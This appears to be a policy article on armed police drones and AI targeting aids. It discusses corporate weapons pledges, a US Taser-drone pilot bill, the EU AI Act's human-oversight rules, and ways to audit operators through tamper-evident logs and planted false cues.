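Later that year, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics companies pledged in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Brinc, which once advertised a Taser drone for the Mexican border, also says it will not sell armed drones. Even sincere pledges can fail, because a buyer may fit a weapon after delivery or a company can drop its pledge.

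In June 2026, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, publicly backed away from restrictions on arming the company's drones. A podcast host asked him about the impression that Skydio restricted the military from arming them. Bry replied, "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong," and called it misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. EFF concluded that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with the drones. That goes somewhat further than the exchange, which was about soldiers, but the worry is reasonable because Skydio supplies whole fleets to American police and changed its policy without a vote by any elected body.

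Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to begin pilot programmes at schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. Its drones are meant to distract a gunman, crash into them and fire irritants at them. EFF objects that the demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman who shoots at a small drone may hit pupils running behind it. The first objection is serious, because aiming in a corridor full of fleeing teenagers is difficult for both a tracker and a human pilot. Even so, armed drones are easiest to justify in emergencies like an active shooting, when someone is killing people and every minute matters.

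### Arguments for allowing some weapons

A bill in the US Congress would test that kind of use. The Office of Senator Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia, describes a pilot programme in which police could respond to an active shooter or a hostage-taking with a drone carrying a "non-lethal" weapon such as a Taser. SWAT teams would get faster FAA approval. The argument is that a drone could stop an attacker without an officer entering the line of fire or shooting to kill, which might save the hostages, the officer and the attacker.

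The U.S. *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* would create an exception to the existing ban on drones with dangerous weapons while otherwise reaffirming it. The House version would give the FAA two months to set up the pilot. But the FAA specialises in keeping aircraft apart and protecting people on the ground from falling aircraft, and has much less experience judging whether a Taser shot was necessary.

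Supporters of a pilot can also point out that a total ban may not stop police from using force in an emergency. The Dallas police had no armed robot, so they attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot. With a Taser drone they might have taken the gunman alive, although Tasers often fail when a probe misses or thick clothing stops it. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, adds that people who want armed robots also have reason to want rules. If an unregulated weapon misfires and injures a bystander, police could lose the weapon in the backlash, and perhaps unarmed search-and-rescue robots as well.

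A trial would be more useful if it measured results. According to the World Journal article, a February 2026 study by the Criminal Law and Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, found that police drones shorten response times but found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or the use of force. Those drones are unarmed, so the study cannot show what a Taser drone would do. It does show that police can use drones for years without evidence to confirm the plausible claim that they make policing safer.

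The case for permitting armed drones is therefore strongest for a narrow exception in which one identifiable attacker threatens someone's life and the weapon hits only one person. Describing the drones' use as "de-escalation" does little to justify a broader exception for crowds, and neither does calling their weapons "non-lethal", since Tasers sometimes kill.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

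The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed human oversight duties of any current law. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

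These duties cover much of what an operator needs for real control, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum rate of wrong approvals. An operator who understands automation bias can still follow a wrong cue. An agency could comply by giving a lecture on automation bias and fitting a stop button, and outsiders would still not know how its operators behave.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each checker accepts 8.3% of wrong matches, the rate at which the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, and their errors are independent, both will accept a wrong match about 0.7% of the time. If each accepts 30%, that rises to 9%. But their errors will often not be independent, because both people are looking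 at the same blurred face, and a second checker who sees that a colleague has already approved the match may add almost nothing.

The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the agencies most likely to use force after a match. It needs a basis in law, so a police chief cannot waive the second check just because it takes too long.

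Whether a targeting aid counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The Act's list includes systems that detect or identify people in border control, so a detector that finds people near a border would probably qualify. The list for police covers biometric identification, profiling and certain assessments of a person's risk of offending. It doesn't clearly cover software that labels an unidentified man in a crowd a "stone-thrower". The two-person check would not apply to him, because nobody has identified him.

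The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If a government uses a military targeting aid for ordinary policing, the Act applies. Cases are harder to decide when a government describes a border operation as national security. Because the Act regulates AI, it does not cover an officer who flies a drone manually and judges by eye where to drop gas.

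The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and border control. Under the Act as adopted, systems that public authorities were using before the original start date have until August 2030 to comply. Article 14 may therefore not apply to the software involved if someone is injured today.

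### Whether the Geneva talks cover policing

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

The rules on autonomous weapons under discussion at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not, by default, cover police at a protest. The convention governs armed conflict, and its scope clause excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A new protocol can set a different scope, so governments could extend the rules to policing, and Human Rights Watch has long asked for a treaty that covers it. Even then, rules for autonomous weapons alone would not cover the human-operated armed drones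 that police fly today, so national law will matter more for those.

### What records can reveal

If a government allows armed drones or targeting aids, it can require agencies to produce evidence of human control, starting with a complete log. For every cue, the log should contain the video, the label and box as the operator saw them, the hidden confidence score, the threshold, the software version, the drone's height and the time of each click. It should also record who approved the force and who released the weapon and, if these were different people, any radio message between them.

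The log has to include cues that the operator refused or let lapse. If an agency keeps only the cues that led to a shot, an auditor cannot tell how often operators refused. Response times are particularly useful because if operators typically approve a cue 0.8 seconds after it appears, they can hardly have examined the person's hands and surroundings.

An agency could alter a log after an injury. To make such changes detectable, the software can number the entries and attach to each one a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then breaks the match with every later fingerprint. An outside body should hold copies of recent fingerprints, because otherwise the agency could recalculate the whole chain. This method exposes later tampering, but if someone switched off a camera beforehand, it shows only a gap in the record.

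The share of cues that operators refuse is easy to calculate from a log, but it doesn't show how well they catch the detector's errors. An agency therefore has to publish it together with the detector's measured error rate. Suppose operators refused 10 of 1,000 cues. If the detector was wrong 100 times, they accepted at least 90 wrong cues. If it was wrong five times, they refused at least five correct ones. In the invented crowd of 5,000, where 9.5 of about 109 flags were correct, operators who refused half the flags might look careful, but they would still have accepted at least 45 false ones.

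The screen can first show the person without the software's label, which separates the operator's judgement from the software's. The operator records "threat", "no threat" or "cannot tell", then sees the label and makes a final decision. Suppose an operator first marks 40 people as no threat but approves force against 25 of them after seeing the label. The log then shows that the software changed the decision in those 25 cases, and a reviewer can watch the videos to check whether it pointed out something real. In the experiments on random advice, answering first did not stop most people from deferring to the advice, so this step is more useful for recording the software's influence than for preventing it.

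It is also limited in practice, since an operator watching a whole square may look at a person only because the software drew attention to them. The screen could mark the person's position and delay the words "stone-thrower" for a few seconds, but the marker alone hints that something is wrong.

A limit on drones per operator is simpler. A rule could let one pilot watch four unarmed drones but require full attention on one aircraft once anyone unlocks a weapon. The log would show whether the pilot had other video feeds open or other cues waiting. This would prevent one kind of overload, but in the two-hour drone experiment, even students with little to do lost interest in checking.

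Reviewers from outside the police then have to examine the records. They should pick cases at random as well as looking at those that ended in injury, because a wrong approval that hurt nobody can reveal a problem that later causes a serious injury. They should watch the same video for the same length of time as the operator, with the software's label hidden. If they see no reason for force in 30 of 100 approved cases, the agency has a problem even if nobody has complained. They also need the power to ground the drones, which Axon's ethics board lacked.

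### Testing operators with planted false cues

Logs record what operators did, but often not whether the software's cue was right. Testers can solve this problem by planting false cues. They prepare videos of people known to be harmless, have the software mark them as threats, and count how often operators approve force. They should run the test in a simulator or on a flight with no weapon aboard, because nobody should show false targets to an operator who can fire a real weapon.

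Suppose operators see 300 planted false cues and refuse them all. This does not prove that they would never accept one. Let *p* be the true rate at which they accept false cues of this kind. If each decision is independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

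*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 cues are refused, the true acceptance rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 refusals in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of cues gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. With only 30 cues, all refused, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, which is worse than the West Point cadets' rate.

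A figure of 1% is about what operators needed in the invented crowd for nine in ten of the people hit to be stone-throwers. A test with fewer than about 300 cues therefore cannot show that operators are good enough, even if they make no mistakes. A few mistakes raise the limit quickly:

| False cues accepted out of 300 | True rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
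| 3 | 2.6% |
| 25 | about 11% |

The last row is roughly what the cadets' estimated rate would produce.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred clips filmed in daylight from 30 metres show little about how operators would perform in a dark square full of gas, and ten scenes shown 30 times each are much weaker evidence than 300 different scenes. The maker should not choose the clips, because it could pick mistakes that are easy to spot. The agency should repeat the test after a major software update, since operators may check less carefully once the software seems more accurate.

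The figure is also an average for the group. If 30 operators see ten cues each, an operator who accepts 10% of cues on average would still refuse all ten about a third of the time. To show that a particular operator's rate is below 1%, the agency has to give that operator all 300 cues.

An operator could pass the test by refusing everything, so it must include real threats, perhaps filmed with actors throwing foam stones. If officers know that nearly every cue in training is false, they may refuse more readily there than on the street. The best design would hide a few planted cues among many routine exercises, though collecting 300 of them would then take months.

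### Cost, delay and officers' safety

Police agencies can fairly object to the cost. Recording is cheap, since four drones flying for three hours at a typical video rate of 5 megabits per second produce about 27 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The labour costs more. If each planted cue takes a minute, testing one officer takes five hours and testing a unit of 20 takes 100, plus the time to film the clips. That is a substantial burden for a small-town force, but such a force could join a regional programme or do without armed drones.

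Complete logs also reduce the public's privacy, because they preserve hours of video of people who did nothing. The agency can limit this harm by sealing the recordings and deleting them after a fixed period, unless someone was hurt, someone complained or the random review flagged a person in them. The period has to be long enough for an injured person to find a lawyer. The AI Act requires agencies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

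The objection that these rules cause delay is stronger in some situations than in others. A few extra seconds matter a great deal when a gunman is shooting people, but little when police are deciding whether to use gas on a crowd that has stood at a barricade for hours. Officers at the barricade may also be in danger while a pilot completes an on-screen form, though, and it would be hard to defend a rule that made the pilot wait for a second approval while a colleague burned.

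Most of these checks, however, take no time at the moment of decision. The software writes the log automatically, the planted-cue test happens beforehand, and the independent review comes later. Only the second approval and the operator's own judgement before seeing the cue slow down a shot. A law could let an operator skip those two when somebody is about to be killed or seriously injured, provided the log records the reason and a reviewer examines every case. A mere risk of injury to an officer, the much looser limit that police in Chandigarh proposed, should not be enough.
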